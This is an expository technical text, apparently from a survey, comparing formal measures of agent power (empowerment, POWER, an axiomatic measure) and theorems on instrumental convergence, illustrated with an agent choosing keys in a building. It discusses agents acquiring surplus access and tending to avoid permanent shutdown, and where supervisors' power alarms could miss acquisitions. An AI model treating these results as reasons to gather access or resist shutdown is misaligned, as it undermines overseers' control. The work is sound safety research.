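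A supervisor who wants an alarm when an agent gains options therefore has to choose a short enough horizon. With a horizon of one move, empowerment rises when the agent gets the master key, and rises less when it gets the pass. With a horizon of two, neither acquisition raises it, because the measure already includes everything the agent could acquire. The longer horizon is still reasonable, since an agent that can pick up a master key whenever it likes does have access to the whole building.

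Prices can change an agent's empowerment. Tsiokos counts only action sequences whose total cost fits the agent's budget at the start. If the agent can afford the pass but not the master key, its empowerment at the desk over both moves is 1 bit. Giving it enough money for the master key raises its empowerment to 3 bits, even before it buys anything.

Empowerment can fail to distinguish between positions when the horizon is too short or too long. In a maze of 100 squares, Salge and colleagues report five-step values between 3.46 and 5.52 bits, or about 11 to 46 reachable squares. With a horizon of one step, an agent shut in a small room can have the same empowerment as one in an open field, provided the walls are more than a step away. With a horizon of 100 steps, an agent in the maze can reach every square from every other, so its empowerment is log₂ 100 bits everywhere. Salge and colleagues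 call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", in which an all-knowing and all-powerful agent finds no option better than another.

Between these extremes, a local measure can provide information about the whole maze. Squares with high five-step empowerment tended to have a short average distance to all the others, even though the calculation covered only five steps. Tom Anthony and co-authors later found a similar pattern in other environments, but it failed in the grid with the pushable box when the agent was too far away for its horizon to include the box. A supervisor who estimates options over a short horizon assumes that the rest of the system is much like the part nearby, which would be wrong if there were even one powerful credential just out of range.

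A longer horizon can also reveal control that comes from the order of actions. Tsiokos simulated an agent moving left or right around a ring. In one version, the effect of each move depended on a clock that alternated between two phases. Median empowerment one step ahead was 1.05 bits with or without the clock. Two steps ahead, it was 1.66 bits with the clock and 1.12 without, because the clock tended to make "left then right" and "right then left" end in different places. But without the clock, median empowerment had fallen to 1.07 bits at five steps, probably because noise builds up over a fixed plan.

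### What an agent could do and what it does

Klyubin and his co-authors defined empowerment as the most information an agent's actions could carry to its future state, under any way of choosing those actions, including ways the agent will never use. Ji and colleagues call this *potential empowerment*. They use *effective empowerment* for the information the actions carry when the agent follows its actual policy. Their example is a hiker on a mountain that is easier to descend than to climb. At the summit, she has high potential empowerment because many trails are open to her. If she goes down a different trail on different days, her effective empowerment is also high. If she always stays at the summit, her effective empowerment is 0.

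Effective empowerment can never exceed potential empowerment from the same state, but it can be far lower. An agent that holds the master key has a potential empowerment of 3 bits, but if it always walks to room A, its effective empowerment is 0, the same as that of an agent that holds the pass and always walks there. Unused surplus access therefore doesn't change effective empowerment, and a supervisor who estimates empowerment from behaviour alone can't distinguish these two agents.

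Effective empowerment also doesn't measure how firmly an agent controls its future. An agent that reliably walks to room A has control over where it ends up, but if it always goes there, its effective empowerment is zero because its choices never vary. The earlier agent, which learns its task after choosing a key, needs room A with a probability of 0.8 and each of the other six rooms with an equal share of the remaining 0.2. With the master key, it goes wherever the task requires, and its effective empowerment is 1.24 bits. With the pass, it goes to room A when the task is there and otherwise stays in the lobby, which gives 0.72 bits. Its potential empowerment is still 3 bits with the master key and 1 bit with the pass, whatever the probabilities of the tasks.

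Ji and colleagues point out that methods that train a system to acquire many distinguishable skills usually maximise effective empowerment, even when the stated aim is empowerment in general. They know of no method that maximises potential empowerment at scale in continuous environments with many dimensions.

### Empowerment as a radius

Outside deterministic worlds, empowerment isn't the logarithm of a count, so what property of the option set does it measure? Ji and colleagues show that it is a kind of radius. Distance here means *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which measures how badly a forecast q does when outcomes actually follow the distribution p:

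D(p‖q) = Σₛ p(s) log₂ (p(s) / q(s))

Suppose the agent is certain to end in room A. If the forecast gives that room a probability of one half, the divergence is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. The divergence is 2 bits if the forecast gives it a probability of one quarter, and 0 if the forecast is perfect.

Imagine a forecaster who has to commit to a single forecast before learning which policy the agent will follow. The agent then picks the policy that makes the forecast look worst. The forecaster's best result, allowing for this, is exactly the agent's potential empowerment:

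potential empowerment = min over q of max over p of D(p‖q), where p is any distribution in the option set

For the pass, the best forecast gives the lobby and room A a probability of one half each, so the divergence is 1 bit whichever the agent picks. A forecast that favoured the lobby would increase the divergence for room A. For the master key, the best forecast gives each of the eight places a probability of 1/8, and the divergence is 3 bits. For the faulty pass, the best forecast gives the lobby a probability of 0.589 and room A 0.411, and the divergence is 0.763 bits whether the agent stays or tries the door. The scores in the third step of the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm are divergences from the current average outcome, and the algorithm converged when both scores were 0.763 bits.

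The best forecast is the centre of the option set, and the policies that an empowerment-maximising mixture uses all lie at the same distance from it. If one policy were further away than the rest, the agent could make its choices more informative by choosing that policy more often, so the mixture wouldn't yet be the best one. Ji and colleagues also prove that these policies lie at corners of the option set, since a blend of two policies is always closer to the centre than the more distant of the two. Information theorists already knew that a channel's capacity equals a radius of this sort. Ji and colleagues apply this to everything an agent can bring about from a state, including in continuous and noisy environments, which extends an earlier result by Benjamin Eysenbach and co-authors.

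On this account, an agent can have high empowerment without being able to reach many states, as long as its policies lead to clearly different distributions over the states it can reach. But the comparison uses only probabilities, so the two halves of room B count as being as far apart as the lobby and the roof would be. The radius therefore cannot replace the economists' measures of diversity.

Ji and colleagues measure the agent's state when the discounted process stops. In the building, γ = 0.9 therefore has the same effect as a lock that fails one time in ten, because either way an agent heading for room A is still in the lobby with probability 0.1. With this discounting and perfect locks, the pass gives 0.76 bits and the master key 2.56 bits when states are counted by place, the same as with faulty locks and no discounting.

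### Time saved by committing to a skill

Ji and colleagues' other result turns bits into time. Pick a place that the agent might end in, and let it make repeated attempts from the same starting state until it ends there. It can draw a new skill at random for every attempt, or it can commit to one skill and use it every time. The *hitting time* is the number of attempts it needs. Potential empowerment is the largest average value of

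log₂ (expected attempts with a new skill each time) − log₂ (expected attempts with the same skill each time)

where the average is over the skills and the places to which they lead. An agent with the master key that picks among its eight places at random needs eight attempts, on average, to end in room E. If it commits to entering room E, it needs one. The saving is log₂ 8 − log₂ 1 = 3 bits. With the pass, commitment reduces two attempts to one and saves 1 bit.

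"Time saved" is measured in complete attempts from the starting state, not in steps, so a distant room and a nearby one can both take a single attempt. Because of the logarithms, the saving depends on the ratio, so going from 80 attempts to 10 counts as 3 bits, the same as going from 8 to 1. Committing to one skill can also lose time on some outcomes. An agent with the faulty pass that always tries the door needs ten attempts, on average, before the lock fails and leaves it in the lobby. It would need fewer than two if it mixed its skills in the best proportions.

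This result helps to explain why doorways tend to have high empowerment. An agent wandering at random from the middle of an open room will soon reach most nearby squares anyway, but in a doorway between two rooms, which squares it reaches depends heavily on whether it commits to going left or right. Ji and colleagues tested this on 8 × 8 grids with a wall and a small opening. With γ = 0.95, empowerment was highest around the opening, wherever they put it. With γ = 0.5, an opening in the middle of the wall still stood out, but when the opening was in the corner, the highest values were at the centres of the two rooms, because few policies reach the corner before the process stops.

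### An agent that fetches a key

Ji and colleagues also tried a small world much like the building. An agent starts at the bottom of a hallway in a 5 × 5 grid, with a key at the top. Some squares are closed to the agent unless it is carrying the key. The agent can move in four directions, stay where it is, or pick up and put down the key at the top of the hallway, and nothing is random. Ji and colleagues first estimated the potential empowerment of every state, with γ = 0.99, and then trained the agent by reinforcement learning with that estimate as its only reward.

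The trained agent walked up the hallway, picked up the key, returned to the middle of the grid and stayed there. In the same grid without walls or a key, an agent trained this way had gone to the middle. Centrality measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence depends on more than position on the map, and the most central state here was the middle square with the key in hand.

Discounting gives the gridworld agent a reason to fetch the key before it needs it. In the building, taking the master key added nothing when the horizon covered both moves, but under discounting it adds about 0.28 bits because it brings the rooms one step closer. With γ = 0.9, an agent at the desk that plans to enter a room must first spend a step taking the key, so it is still in the lobby with probability 0.19 when the process stops. Counted by place, its empowerment is about 2.28 bits. Once it holds the master key, that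 probability falls to 0.1 and its empowerment rises to 2.56 bits. The gridworld agent also collects its reward at every step, so even a small increase is worth a short walk if the agent keeps it for the rest of a long run.

The experiment is tiny, and Ji and colleagues present it as an illustration of their theorem. The agent fetches a key it doesn't need for any task, but only because they rewarded it solely for empowerment. An agent with a goal of its own would fetch the key only if that helped it reach the goal.

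## POWER: average attainable value over many goals

Turner and colleagues proposed POWER, a measure that, unlike empowerment, takes goals into account. It measures how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over many goals it might have. They start from a view that some philosophers call dispositional, which defines power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. On this view, money is power because it helps with many goals, and a physically restrained person has little power because restraint hinders most goals.

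### From one goal to an average

We start building the measure in the lobby, where the agent already holds its key, if any, and has one move left. Let γ be 0.9. The agent spends the present step in the lobby whatever it does next, and, as before, the discounted weights of all later steps add up to 9. With the pass, the agent has two visit distributions, because that weight of 9 can go either to the lobby or to room A. With the master key it has eight distributions, and with no key it has one.

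The optimal value is the largest total that any available visit distribution f gives for the reward function R:

V*(s, R) = max over f of Σ f(s′) × R(s′), where the sum is over all states s′

Suppose each step in the lobby gives a reward of 0.3 and each step in room A gives 0.7. With the pass, the agent does best by going to room A, for a total reward of 0.3 + 9 × 0.7 = 6.6. With no key, it collects 0.3 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.

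That score covers only one goal. To cover many, we choose a *goal distribution*, which gives a probability to each reward function, and average the optimal value over it. A simple choice is to draw a reward for each of the eight places independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The agent knows the rewards before it moves, so if it can end in n places, it gets the highest of n random draws. On average this is n/(n + 1), because n random points divide the interval into n + 1 gaps of equal average length. The average is therefore 1/2 with no key, 2/3 with the pass and 8/9 with the master key.

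Turner and colleagues found two faults in average optimal value as a measure of power. It includes the reward for the present state, over which the agent has no control, and it usually grows without limit as γ approaches 1. They subtract the present reward and then divide by the total weight of the later steps, γ/(1 − γ):

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over R of [V*(s, R) − R(s)]

| With γ = 0.9 | No key | Pass | Master key |
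|---|---|---|---|
| Average optimal value | 5 | 6.5 | 8.5 |
| Without the present reward | 4.5 | 6 | 8 |
| POWER | 1/2 | 2/3 | 8/9 |

With γ = 0.99, the top row would be 50, 66.5 and 88.5, but the bottom row would stay the same. POWER in the lobby doesn't depend on γ, because the agent's choice takes effect at the next step and is permanent.

Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, derived bounds on POWER for the case where all states draw their rewards independently from the same distribution. The lower bound is the average reward of a single state, and an agent with only one possible future is at this minimum. The value of 1/2 with no key is therefore the average reward the agent gets by luck, without any control over the outcome. The upper bound is the expected highest reward among all the states. An agent with the master key reaches this bound for the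 eight places, since it can get to any of them in one step and stay there.

Because the minimum isn't zero, differences in POWER are more informative than ratios. Adding 10 to every reward would add 10 to all three values and leave the differences between them unchanged. Each additional option also adds less than the one before. The first room a key opens adds 1/6 to the agent's POWER, and the seventh adds 1/72.

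An analyst can estimate POWER in a larger environment by drawing reward functions at random, finding the best policy for each and averaging the results. A bound in Turner's thesis implies that 738 draws are enough to come within 0.05 of the true value with 95 percent probability, if rewards lie between 0 and 1. The number of draws needed doesn't depend on the number of states, but finding each best policy takes longer when there are more states.

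### Seeking POWER relative to another action

Turner and colleagues define power-seeking as a comparison between two actions. Action a seeks more POWER than action b if the expected POWER of the state that follows a is at least as high as that of the state that follows b. At the desk, the expected POWER is 8/9 after taking the master key, 2/3 after taking the pass, and 1/2 after taking no key. Taking the master key therefore seeks more POWER than taking the pass, and taking the pass seeks more than taking no key. So an agent that takes only the access its task requires still seeks POWER relative to taking nothing.

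The definition doesn't compare an action's result with the POWER the agent already had. At the desk, the agent can plan to take the master key and then enter any room, so its POWER is already close to 8/9 if γ is close to 1. Taking the master key barely raises it, and taking the pass lowers it to 2/3. Turner proves that, in the limit γ = 1, moving to a state the agent could already reach with certainty never raises its POWER. With γ = 0.9, its POWER at the desk is 0.85, and taking the master key adds about 0.04 by bringing the rooms one step closer. Empowerment over two moves behaved in much the same way. A supervisor who waits for POWER to rise could miss the acquisition, but comparing it with taking the pass would show a gap of 0.22.

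The comparison uses expected POWER, so it also covers gambles. Suppose an agent that asks for the master key gets it half the time and otherwise gets no key. The expected POWER of asking is the average of 8/9 and 1/2, or about 0.69, so asking seeks more POWER than taking the pass. But seeking more POWER can make an agent worse at achieving its actual goal. If that goal is to be in room A, the agent should take the pass, which always gets it there, because asking for the master key would work only half the time.

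### Delay and reversible moves

POWER gives less weight to options that are further away. Every room is one step from the lobby, but suppose the holder of the master key must first walk ten steps down a corridor to get there, with no choices on the way. With γ = 0.9, its POWER at the start of the corridor is about 0.64, less than the 0.67 of an agent in the lobby with only the pass. If we assume a more patient agent, with γ = 0.99, the figure rises to about 0.85, so the distant master key gives more POWER than the pass.

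A high discount rate has a different drawback, which is that it can make POWER nearly equal across states. Turner and colleagues show that if two states can reach each other with certainty in one step, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, their POWER differs by at most 1 − γ. If the agent could exchange either the pass or the master key for the other in one step, the two keys would differ in POWER by at most 0.01 at γ = 0.99, instead of 0.22. In the limit γ = 1, POWER is the same everywhere if every state can reach every other. Empowerment over a long horizon has the same problem, as Salge and colleagues' example of all-powerful Greek gods shows.

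For a patient agent, then, POWER mainly reflects changes that the agent can't easily undo. This makes it useful for studying shutdown, which is usually permanent from the agent's point of view, but less useful for monitoring software agents. If an agent can get an administrator's password whenever it asks, its POWER is nearly the same before and after it gets the password.

### The goal distribution decides what POWER measures

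Nothing in the formula requires independent uniform rewards. If we put all the weight on the task of being in room A, with a reward of 1 there and 0 elsewhere, POWER becomes 0 with no key and 1 with either the pass or the master key. The master key's advantage disappears. Other distributions give other answers:

| Goal distribution | No key | Pass | Master key | Master key's advantage over the pass |
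|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent uniform rewards | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.22 |
| Room A for certain | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Room A with probability 0.8, otherwise one of the other six rooms | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Each place pays 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0 | 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Staying in the lobby for certain | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The third row repeats the option values calculated earlier because POWER, like Kreps's formula, averages the best available result over possible goals. The fourth row shows that the shape of the reward distribution matters even when it is the same for every place. If good places are rare, an agent needs many options to have a fair chance of finding one, so the master key's advantage is larger than with uniform rewards.

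The last row illustrates Turner and colleagues' own observation that a distribution that rewards only a dead-end state gives that state the highest possible POWER. An agent without a key can only stay in the lobby, but it has as much POWER as any agent in the building if staying there is the only goal that counts. Turner and colleagues respond with theorems that hold for most ways of assigning rewards to states, but any single value of POWER still depends on the reward distribution used.

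The same formula can therefore measure general-purpose ability, ability at one task, or anything in between. Suppose the goal is room A with probability p, and otherwise the places get independent uniform rewards. The master key's advantage over the pass is then (1 − p) × 2/9, which is 0.22 when p is 0, 0.022 when p is 0.9, and 0 when p is 1. Two analysts who agree about the building could report any of these figures, depending on the p they choose.

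Whoever chooses the distribution also has to decide which options are alike. If the landlord divides room B in two and each half gets its own independent reward, the master key's POWER rises from 8/9 to 9/10, but it stays at 8/9 if both halves always get the same reward. POWER is an improvement on a plain count of options, which can't represent this similarity.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* illustrates this difficulty with an imaginary region called Dreamland. An agent that enters can never leave, but it can move between any two of Dreamland's states in a single step. Each state corresponds to a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has 99 states, the agent can also stay in any of them, and their rewards are independent and uniform, an agent there has a POWER of 0.99, more than it would have with the master key. If all 99 states share one reward,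 its POWER is only 1/2, the same as a permanently shut-down agent's.

According to the paper, defenders of the theory can either accept that most agents would be drawn to counting sheep or agree that an agent would value such similar states alike, which undermines arguments based on the number of states. The second answer seems right for the measure itself. If so, independent rewards are a poor default whenever a model contains many near-copies of the same state, as models of computer systems often do.

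The paper also objects to some connotations of the word "power". In this theory, an agent with more POWER is better placed to achieve its goals, whatever they are. An agent could seek POWER to save whales or drink green tea. A high POWER value doesn't show that the agent controls people or wants to. To connect POWER to harm, we would need to know what the agent is trying to do and how its options affect everyone else's options.

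### Where POWER and empowerment disagree

With independent uniform rewards, POWER and empowerment both rank the master key first, the pass second and no key last. Turner and colleagues constructed small environments in which the two measures give different rankings, and we can restate their cases with rooms.

Suppose the agent can go from the lobby to room A or room B but must return to the lobby on the next step. After an odd number of steps, it can be in either room, so its empowerment is 1 bit. After an even number, it can only be in the lobby, so its empowerment is 0. Empowerment therefore has no limit as the number of steps grows. POWER approaches 7/12 as γ approaches 1, because the agent spends half its time in the better of the two rooms, worth 2/3 on average, and half in the lobby, worth 1/2.

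Their other case involves sequential choices. A building has two rooms downstairs and two upstairs. The agent enters one of the downstairs rooms, climbs to an upstairs room at the next step and stays there. In one version, each downstairs room has a single staircase to the room directly above it. In the other, each has stairs to both upstairs rooms. In both versions, the agent can be in either of two rooms after one step and either of two after two steps, so its empowerment is 1 bit at every horizon.

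But the agent has more freedom in the second version. Suppose the west room downstairs and the east room upstairs each give a reward of 1 per step, and the other rooms give none. With single staircases, the agent can collect only one of these rewards, but with stairs to both rooms it can collect the first and then go on to the second. With independent uniform rewards and γ = 0.5, POWER is about 0.62 with single staircases and 0.67 with stairs to both rooms. As γ approaches 1, the gap closes because the single step downstairs hardly affects the value.

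In both of the two-state rooms described earlier, an agent in the lower state has 1 bit of empowerment at every horizon, but its POWER differs. In the right room, its POWER is 2/3, because it can settle in whichever state gives more reward. In the left room, its POWER is about 0.59 with γ = 0.9, because it can be in the upper state only every other step.

All these cases arise because empowerment, as Salge and colleagues present it, depends only on the state at the end of a fixed horizon. Turner and colleagues allow that an adjusted version might handle them, perhaps one that measures the channel from actions to whole trajectories. An observer who saw both rooms on the agent's route could learn 1 bit from it with single staircases and 2 bits with stairs to both. The discounted version that Ji and colleagues use wouldn't help with the staircases, because it also depends on a single state,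 the one where the process stops. These cases therefore support taking the whole path into account, which an information measure can also do.

Empowerment and POWER differ more deeply when outcomes involve chance. An agent that can either stay in the lobby or take the lift to a random room has 1 bit of empowerment, the same as with the pass. With independent uniform rewards, its POWER is about 0.63, compared with 0.67 for the pass. The lift's expected reward is the average over seven rooms, which is seldom as high as a single room's reward can be. Empowerment reflects only that the agent's choice makes a recognisable difference, while POWER also reflects whether the agent can aim for the outcome it wants.

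### Axioms for combining goals

POWER combines goals by averaging, but other rules are possible. Heitzig and Potham chose theirs by setting out what a measure of a person's power should satisfy. They start with the person's capability to attain each goal, which is the probability of reaching it, discounted for delay. They then require the following of any rule that combines these capabilities:

1. Only the number of goals at each level of capability matters, and not which goals they are.
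2. A higher capability for any goal means more power, with no sudden jumps.
3. If a person is equally capable of attaining some goal in two situations, that goal doesn't affect which situation gives more power.
4. Adding an unattainable goal to the list changes nothing.
5. Shifting capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power.
6. Discounting every capability by the same factor doesn't change how situations rank.
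7. If two parts of life don't interact, and each goal combines one aim from each part, a person's power overall is the sum of the powers in the two parts.

Heitzig and Potham prove that these conditions leave almost no freedom. The first four force the measure to apply one function to every capability and add up the results. The fifth, which they call *reliability preference*, makes that function curve upwards, and the sixth makes it a power of the capability, with an exponent ζ (zeta) greater than 1. The seventh supplies a logarithm:

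power = log₂ Σ (capability for the goal)^ζ, where the sum is over the goals on the list

If each goal is to be in one particular place, POWER is a weighted average of the capabilities, which corresponds to an exponent of exactly 1. The fifth condition rules out that exponent. The logarithm matters less because it changes the scale but not the order. The main disagreements are about how much an unreliable option should count and whether some goals should count more than others.

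Heitzig and Potham illustrate reliability preference by comparing a choice between two certain outcomes with a choice between two coin tosses. Suppose the agent has to leave the lobby in a lift with two buttons. In a reliable lift, one button leads to room A and the other to room B. In an erratic lift, one button leads to A or B with equal probability, and the other leads to C or D with equal probability. The goals are the four rooms, and there is no discounting.

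| Measure | Reliable lift | Erratic lift |
|---|---|---|
| Rooms the agent might end in | 2 | 4 |
| Empowerment | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| POWER, with each room equally likely to be the goal | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| POWER, with independent uniform rewards | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Axiomatic measure, ζ = 2 | 1 bit | 0 bits |

A count gives the erratic lift a higher score because it includes every room the agent has any chance of reaching. Empowerment gives the lifts the same score because the button can be identified equally well from the outcome in both. The two rows for POWER show that its ranking depends on which goals are averaged. If each goal gives value to only one room, the lifts tie, because two rooms reached for certain add up to the same as four reached half the time. If every room has some value, the erratic lift scores lower because each button offers only the average of two rooms. With the four rooms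 as goals, Heitzig and Potham's measure gives the reliable lift a higher score for any ζ above 1, but a different list of goals can reverse this. If the goals were "A or B" and "C or D", the erratic lift would score 1 bit because the agent could attain either goal for certain, while the reliable lift would score 0 because the agent could attain only the first.

The pass with a faulty lock shows how strong the preference for reliability is. This table gives that pass's gain over having no key, as a share of a perfect pass's gain. The axiomatic measure uses ζ = 2 and takes the lobby and room A as possible goals, while POWER uses independent uniform rewards.

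| How often the pass works | POWER | Empowerment | Axiomatic measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 90% | 76% | 86% |
| 50 percent | 50% | 32% | 32% |
| 10 percent | 10% | 5% | 1% |

Heitzig and Potham want an AI system to protect what people can depend on, so it makes sense that they give little weight to outcomes people are unlikely to achieve. The same weighting would be risky in an alarm for AI agents, because it would discount a stolen password that works one time in ten even more heavily than empowerment does.

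The seven axioms require only that ζ be greater than 1, so one could reasonably accept them all and still reject Heitzig and Potham's case for ζ = 2, which rests on symmetry. If a person can bring about any of k outcomes for certain, the measure is log₂ k. If chance picks among the k outcomes with equal probability whatever the person does, the measure is (1 − ζ) log₂ k. They suggest that the second person should be as far below zero as the first is above it, and only ζ = 2 achieves this. With ζ = 2, an agent that has to take the lift to one of seven random rooms scores about −2.8 bits, if the rooms are the only goals on the list. Its empowerment is 0, and with independent uniform rewards its POWER is 1/2, both the same as for an agent locked in the lobby.

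The first axiom has its own drawback. If every goal counts equally, the choice of which goals to list weights the score, as probabilities do in POWER. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the list may include many more variations of some goals than of others, that some goals may be much broader than others, and that someone could manipulate the list. They suggest instead making each possible state a goal. This removes the need for a separate list, but the score then depends on how finely the model divides the world into states, as a simple count does.

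### What an agent knows how to do

POWER assumes that the agent will find the best policy for every goal. Turner and colleagues point out that this can give odd results. Some sequence of actions would lead you to buy the winning lottery ticket, but it seems wrong to conclude that you have the power to win the lottery. Suppose room E in the building has a keypad that accepts one six-digit code, and an agent without a key can enter one code before its move. Its POWER is 2/3, the same as with the pass, even if it has no idea what the code is, because one of its possible policies enters the right digits. Standard empowerment would also count room E as open.

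To deal with this, Turner and colleagues define a version of POWER that replaces the optimal policy with the best policy the agent knows for each goal. They illustrate it with an agent that first chooses between two branches. The left branch leads to either of two end states, both easy for the agent to find. The right branch leads to three, but two of them can each be reached only by one particular action, and the number of available actions has about ten billion digits. With independent uniform rewards and γ = 1, ordinary POWER is 2/3 on the left and 3/4 on the right. If the agent can't find the two rare actions, the right branch effectively offers one end state, and its POWER under the new definition is only 1/2.

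The agent can then gain this kind of power without changing anything in its environment. Before it has learned anything, it acts at random and has a value of 1/2. The value rises to 3/4 once the agent knows how to reach the three easy end states, and to 5/6 if it learns to reach all five.

Heitzig and Potham build limited skill into their measure by calculating a person's capability for each goal from a model of how that person would behave when pursuing it. Extra options can then reduce the person's power. In one example, a person chooses among k actions, each of which achieves a different goal. The person usually picks the right one but is more likely to make a mistake as k grows. With a moderate error rate and ζ = 2, the measure peaks at 2.4 bits with about 19 options and falls to 1.5 bits with 100. If the person never made mistakes, the measure would keep rising with k, as POWER does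 under independent uniform rewards.

With the keypad, ordinary POWER measures the options an AI agent would have if it had the code, while the version based on known policies measures the options it has now. A supervisor who relies on the second figure has to recalculate it whenever the agent might have learned something, for instance after it has read a file that contains the code.

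## Resources that serve many goals

An option count, empowerment, and POWER with independent rewards all rank the master key above the pass, but we can't tell from these measures whether an agent would choose the key. Omohundro and Bostrom argued that agents with very different goals would gather the same resources, and several researchers have since tried to turn that argument into a theorem. Their results depend on their assumptions about what an agent must give up to get a resource and where its goals come from.

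### Extra options at no cost

The simplest result needs no probabilities. A holder of the master key can do everything that a holder of the pass can do, so whatever the agent's goal,

best value with the master key ≥ best value with the pass

The larger set still contains the smaller set's best option. But the inequality is not strict, and the two keys tie when the task is to be in room A.

It also assumes the larger set is free. If the master key costs c more than the pass, the agent gains from it only when the best of the six extra rooms is worth over c more than the better of the lobby and room A. Suppose the agent knows how much it values each place, and these values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1.

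| Extra cost of the master key | Chance that the agent does strictly better with it |
|---|---|
| 0 | 75% |
| 0.1 | 59% |
| 0.2 | 45% |
| 0.5 | 14% |

With no extra cost, the other 25 percent of agents are indifferent between the keys. With any cost at all, they prefer the pass.

### Taking resources from elsewhere

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares modelled resources directly in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016). Thorstad describes and criticises their model in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). In the model, a universe consists of separate regions. At each step, an agent divides its resources among the regions and picks an action in each. Resources spent in a region may yield new resources, and unspent resources carry over to the next step.

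A "cheap lunch" is a plan for one region that always returns at least the resources the agent put in, and sometimes more. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove three theorems about such plans:

1. If an agent doesn't care what happens in a region, adding an affordable cheap lunch there to a best plan gives another best plan.
2. If the extra resources would also let the agent do better elsewhere than it could by taking nothing from the region, every best plan takes resources from it.
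3. The same is true of a region the agent does care about, provided that the gain is larger than the most the region's condition can matter to the agent.

Their illustration is a universe made of bits, each of which is unspent (1), spent (0) or disordered (X). Turning a 1 into an X yields a unit of energy, and turning a 0 into a 1 uses one up. The agent wants to maximize the number of 1s, weighted by region.

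Suppose region A has weight 1 and contains five 0s, while region B has weight 0.2 and contains eight 1s. The agent turns five of B's bits into Xs and uses the energy on A, gaining 1 and losing 0.2 with each exchange. Then it stops, because A has no 0s left and the agent slightly prefers to leave B's last three bits as they are. If B had weight 0, turning those three bits into Xs would make no difference to the agent. The first theorem therefore allows for an agent that takes more than it can use, but doesn't show that an agent has a reason to do so.

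These results rest on several assumptions:

- The value of the universe is the sum of the values of its regions.
- What happens next in a region depends only on its current state and on what the agent does there, so nobody in another region can come to its defence.
- The agent can spend resources from one region in any other.
- The agent carries out the best plan for a fixed number of steps, and late steps count as much as early ones.
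- The weights come from outside the model.

Thorstad finds the first two theorems unsurprising, and compares them to his grinding coffee beans every morning because he cares little for their welfare. He adds that designers could give the region where people live a large weight, so that the agent would move resources into it. This is a fair criticism, because the model takes its weights as given. The third theorem adds something, though, because it implies that a little concern won't protect a region. In the example, the agent cares about B but still strips most of it. B would be safe only if its weight were at least as high as that of every region that still had 0s to fill.

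### Swapping rewards between outcomes

Turner and colleagues count the goals that favour each choice, without assuming what the agent values. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, illustrate this with the video game *Pac-Man*, simplified to three endings. If the player goes left, a ghost kills him, and if he goes right, he can end with a cherry or an apple. The values 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to the three endings in six ways. Death is best in two of them, and a fruit is best in the other four.

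The general argument compares a smaller branch of options with a larger one that contains a *copy* of it. A copy exists when swapping certain states in pairs turns each option in the smaller branch into one in the larger.

1. Take any reward function that makes the smaller branch strictly better.
2. Swap the rewards of the paired states.
3. The copy inside the larger branch is now worth what the smaller branch was worth before. The smaller branch is now worth what the copy was worth, which was at most the old value of the larger branch. The larger branch is therefore strictly better.
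4. Two different reward functions remain different after the swap, so every arrangement that favours the smaller branch has its own partner that favours the larger.

The larger branch is therefore strictly better for at least as many arrangements of the rewards as the smaller one. This holds for any starting reward function, and the rewards don't have to be drawn independently or uniformly. Turner and colleagues compare it to a vote among the arrangements, which the larger branch can't lose. They prove similarly that if one state's options include a copy of another's, the first state has more POWER than the second under at least as many arrangements of any goal distribution as the reverse.

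An exact copy has to match in both number and timing, and few environments are that regular. Turner and colleagues therefore add a version for agents that care only about their long-run average reward. Value then depends only on where the agent can settle, not on how it gets there. If it can settle in several states, it tends not to settle in any particular one. Designers often model shutdown as a single state that the agent can never leave, so most arrangements of the rewards favour avoiding it.

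The same theorem implies that a robot tends not to stay forever at any particular spot in a room. It may still pass through that spot, because it can leave again, but it can't leave shutdown. The proof therefore depends on shutdown being permanent and only one ending among many, and doesn't involve a desire to survive.

### Eleven endings or eight places

To apply this argument to the keys, we have to decide whether the agent's reward can depend on which key it holds at the end. So far, the reward has depended only on the agent's location. Suppose instead that being in room A with the pass can earn a different reward from being there with the master key. There are then 11 combinations of key and final location: one with no key, two with the pass and eight with the master key.

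If the 11 rewards are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, each combination has a 1 in 11 chance of having the highest reward. For an agent patient enough to ignore its one step in the lobby, the master key is optimal with probability 8/11, or about 73 percent. The pass is optimal with probability 2/11, and taking no key with probability 1/11.

By the inclusion argument, the master key is never worse than the alternatives if reward depends only on place. It ties with the pass when the best place is the lobby or room A, and it is the best choice outright when the best place is one of the other six rooms. An agent that broke ties at random would take the master key about 85 percent of the time (41/48).

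| What the reward depends on | Master key is one of the best choices | Master key is the only best choice |
|---|---|---|
| Key and place, with 11 independent rewards | 73% | 73% |
| Place alone, with 8 independent rewards | 100% | 75% |
| Being in room A | 100% | 0% |

In the first row, more than a quarter of agents turn down a free master key, because each prefers some ending with the pass or with no key. A designer who penalised an agent for holding the master key would give it such a goal. Rewards that depend only on place can't represent a preference against holding the key.

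### Several copies, and agents that don't maximise

Turner and colleagues asked whether a branch that contains several copies of another has a correspondingly larger advantage, and Turner and Tadepalli proved that it does. If the larger branch contains n separate copies of the smaller one, at least n times as many arrangements of the rewards strictly favour the larger branch as favour the smaller. The larger branch does at least as well as the smaller in n/(n + 1) of all arrangements.

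With 11 separate endings, the master key's eight endings divide into four pairs, each a copy of the pass's two endings. The bound is therefore four to one, the same as the ratio of 8/11 to 2/11. If the desk offered only the pass and the master key, the master key would be better in four out of five arrangements.

The result also covers agents that don't look for the best outcome. An agent that minimises its reward follows the same pattern, since minimising one reward function is the same as maximising its negative. A satisficer, which picks at random among outcomes above some threshold, follows the pattern more weakly. In the *Pac-Man* example with a threshold of 3, it favours the fruits in two of the six arrangements and is equally likely to choose death or a fruit in the other four.

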